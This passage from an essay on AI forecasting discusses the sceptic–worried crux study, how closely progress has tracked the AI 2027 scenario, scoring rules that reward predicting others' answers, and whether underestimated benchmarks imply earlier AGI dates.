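which is exactly the gap they started with. A "yes" would nearly end the disagreement, but the more likely "no" would widen it. Each person's estimate stays the same on average, so if both agree on the chance of a "yes", the expected gap stays the same too, unless an answer would make them swap sides. To narrow the gap, a question has to be one on which the camps make different predictions. The tournament had already shown how rare such questions are.

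AI's near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were weak cruxes. The worried group cared most about research on getting AI to share human goals, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and AI that seeks power in harmful ways. Both groups thought they would learn a lot if their own peers changed their minds. They may have trusted their peers to notice new evidence, or they may have felt social pressure to agree with them.

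Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. They differed widely on when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of one of several very bad outcomes from AI, close to the worried group's 40%. Perfect forecasts of AGI's arrival would therefore not resolve most of their disagreement about 2100.

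Most of the study's questions resolve by 2030, and the results will show which camp forecast better over seven years. The institute leaves open how much either camp's success should count as evidence about 2100.

### Grading a scenario as it unfolds

*AI 2027* gives dates for a series of events, which can be checked one by one before its main prediction comes due. The AI Futures Project found that the scenario's measures for 2025 had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the overall pace had risen to 70–90% of the scenario's by August 2026.

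If progress continues at a constant share r of the predicted pace, an event predicted for t months after the scenario's publication in April 2025 will arrive t/r months after publication. An event predicted for April 2027 (t = 24) would arrive in about May 2028 at 65% of the pace, or in about the middle of 2027 at 90%. By this measure, the scenario's dates were never off by many years, at least for its early stages.

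The scenario's grade depends heavily on the measure used. Todd points out that the largest AI company in the scenario earns $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was already speeding up AI research by as much as it does in the scenario five months later.

That last result relies on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times by taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). But METR wouldn't have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The same formula then gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4 times, so "five months ahead" is much less certain than it sounds.

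The scenario has no probabilities, and Todd describes it as its authors' single most likely path, which can be earlier than their median forecast. The group's forecasting model does give probabilities, and it did badly here. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version had assigned a probability under 4% to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times by November. If METR's central estimate is right, the result would favor a rival model that had assigned it 20% by a factor of five. The model underestimated progress, although the group is among those that critics most often accuse of overestimating it.

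A good score on the 2025 and 2026 predictions also provides little support for the scenario's later ones, because many people who expect no AI takeover would have predicted better coding systems and higher revenue too. The scenario differs from their views in predicting that automated research will make AI progress explosively fast, and only measures of that acceleration, such as METR's, test this prediction.

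### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Markers and movement can reveal a bad forecast, but neither gives people a reason to think hard about 2100 in the first place. The 2022 tournament tried to provide one by paying participants for predicting what others would answer about dates after 2030. In a simple version, someone who gives probability x loses

(x − m)²

where m is the median answer of some other group. The best x is whatever the person expects m to be. If everyone believes that the others are well informed and are trying to find the truth, the easiest way to predict their answer is to work out the right one. The organisers can also pay up within weeks.

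The scoring formula doesn't include the actual outcome. Suppose someone believes the risk of extinction is 10% but expects the other forecasters to say 1%. If the others do say 1%, answering 1% carries no penalty, and answering 10% carries a penalty of 0.0081. If everyone expects everyone else to say 1%, they can all keep saying it, whatever they privately believe. People with unusual knowledge are penalized most for using it, unless they can persuade the others first, and hardly anyone in the tournament did.

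According to one comment on the tournament's summary of its AI forecasts, the people who best predicted others' answers also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. This would favour the sceptics if skill at predicting other people's answers carries over to predicting events. But sceptical answers were also more common among superforecasters, and people with typical views can easily guess typical answers. When the tournament's short-range questions resolved, accuracy on them had almost no correlation with beliefs about risk.

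Agreement between groups is weak evidence for the same reason. Hadshar quotes one of the tournament's teams, which argued for deferring somewhat to Cotra, the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the Metaculus crowd. Another argument was that the Metaculus date had recently moved closer. If superforecasters move towards Metaculus because Metaculus moved, treating both as separate support for an earlier date counts the same evidence twice.

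### Do missed benchmarks mean AGI dates are too late?

Forecasters have underestimated enough AI results that many people suspect their AGI dates are too late as well. Todd argues that over the past 18 months nearly everyone expected too little progress, with superforecasters and the public furthest off and only the heads of AI companies slightly too optimistic. He includes himself, having forecast in August 2025 that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 it was already 94%. Superforecasters also underestimated revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026. The two companies passed $100 billion in July.

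Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He wasn't sure that the faster trend since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of progress in percentage points, but when scores are low, a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. Both mistakes are general and could easily affect a forecast of when AGI will arrive.

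How far a faster trend brings AGI forward depends on a simple relationship:

years until AGI = remaining distance ÷ speed

Someone who expects AGI in 2050 and learns that AI is advancing 1.5 times as fast as they thought should cut the remaining 24 years to 16, which gives 2042. But the same news can also show that more progress remains than they thought. For example, they may have assumed that a system able to solve research-level mathematics would be nearly able to do every office job, and then learned that it isn't. If their estimate of the remaining progress also grows by half, the date stays at 2050.

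Kokotajlo's revision in April 2026 shows how much the estimated distance depends on judgement. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that he cut his estimate of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, he also lowered his estimate of the task horizon AI would need to replace software engineers, from three years to one at an 80% success rate. The record horizon that month was 1.5 hours. The table shows how much each change shortens the forecast, assuming a constant doubling time and a 2,000-hour working year.

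| Required horizon | Doubling time | Doublings needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.5 months | 12.0 | 66 months |
| 3 years | 4 months | 12.0 | 48 months |
| 1 year | 4 months | 10.4 | 42 months |

Kokotajlo's own date is earlier because he expects the doublings to get faster. Here, the measured change in speed moves the date 18 months earlier, and the unmeasured change in the required horizon moves it another six. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had concluded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite task horizon would be enough. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies.

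People who expect AGI late often disagree with those who expect it early about how far AI still has to go, rather than how fast it is improving, because they doubt that benchmarks measure the remaining distance well. Epoch AI points out that RE-Bench, for instance, gives models tidy machine-learning problems with quick feedback and little going on in parallel. Real AI research has none of those advantages and can involve millions of lines of code. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says more broadly that models are becoming more impressive as fast as people with early AGI dates predict, but more useful only as fast as people with late dates predict. If so, we would expect both groups to forecast benchmarks about equally well, as they did in AI Digest's survey.

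Metaculus' record is some evidence against inferring earlier AGI dates from benchmark forecasts that were too low. In mid-2023, after two years in which forecasters had badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was January 2026. That month has passed and the question is still open, so the date was apparently too early. But this is only one question, and half of all such medians should be too early even if forecasters are well calibrated. The question may also still be open because nobody has tested a system on Montezuma's Revenge under the required conditions.

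Todd and most other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. Forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late mostly agreed on this, so the result doesn't yet show which group is right.

Revenue is better evidence for earlier dates, because it measures what customers will pay for, and it rose faster than even AI Digest's optimistic respondents expected. METR's estimate about Anthropic is more relevant, since it concerns real research, including the complications that RE-Bench leaves out. Lifland and colleagues used it and other data to derive several dates for AI that could replace human AI researchers, ranging from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Most of these calculations draw on Anthropic's own figures or on METR's estimate about Anthropic, so they would probably all be wrong if that company is unusual or the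 estimate is too high. thezvi thinks the chance of such an AI in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

How far someone should move a late AGI date depends on why they chose it. A person who chose 2050 because they expected benchmark scores to rise slowly was wrong about their main reason and should bring the date forward, perhaps by many years. Ege Erdil's late date rests on doubts about benchmarks, so a 94% score on FrontierMath gives him little reason to change his mind. If METR is right that the pace of real research at Anthropic has doubled, that is much harder to reconcile with his view.
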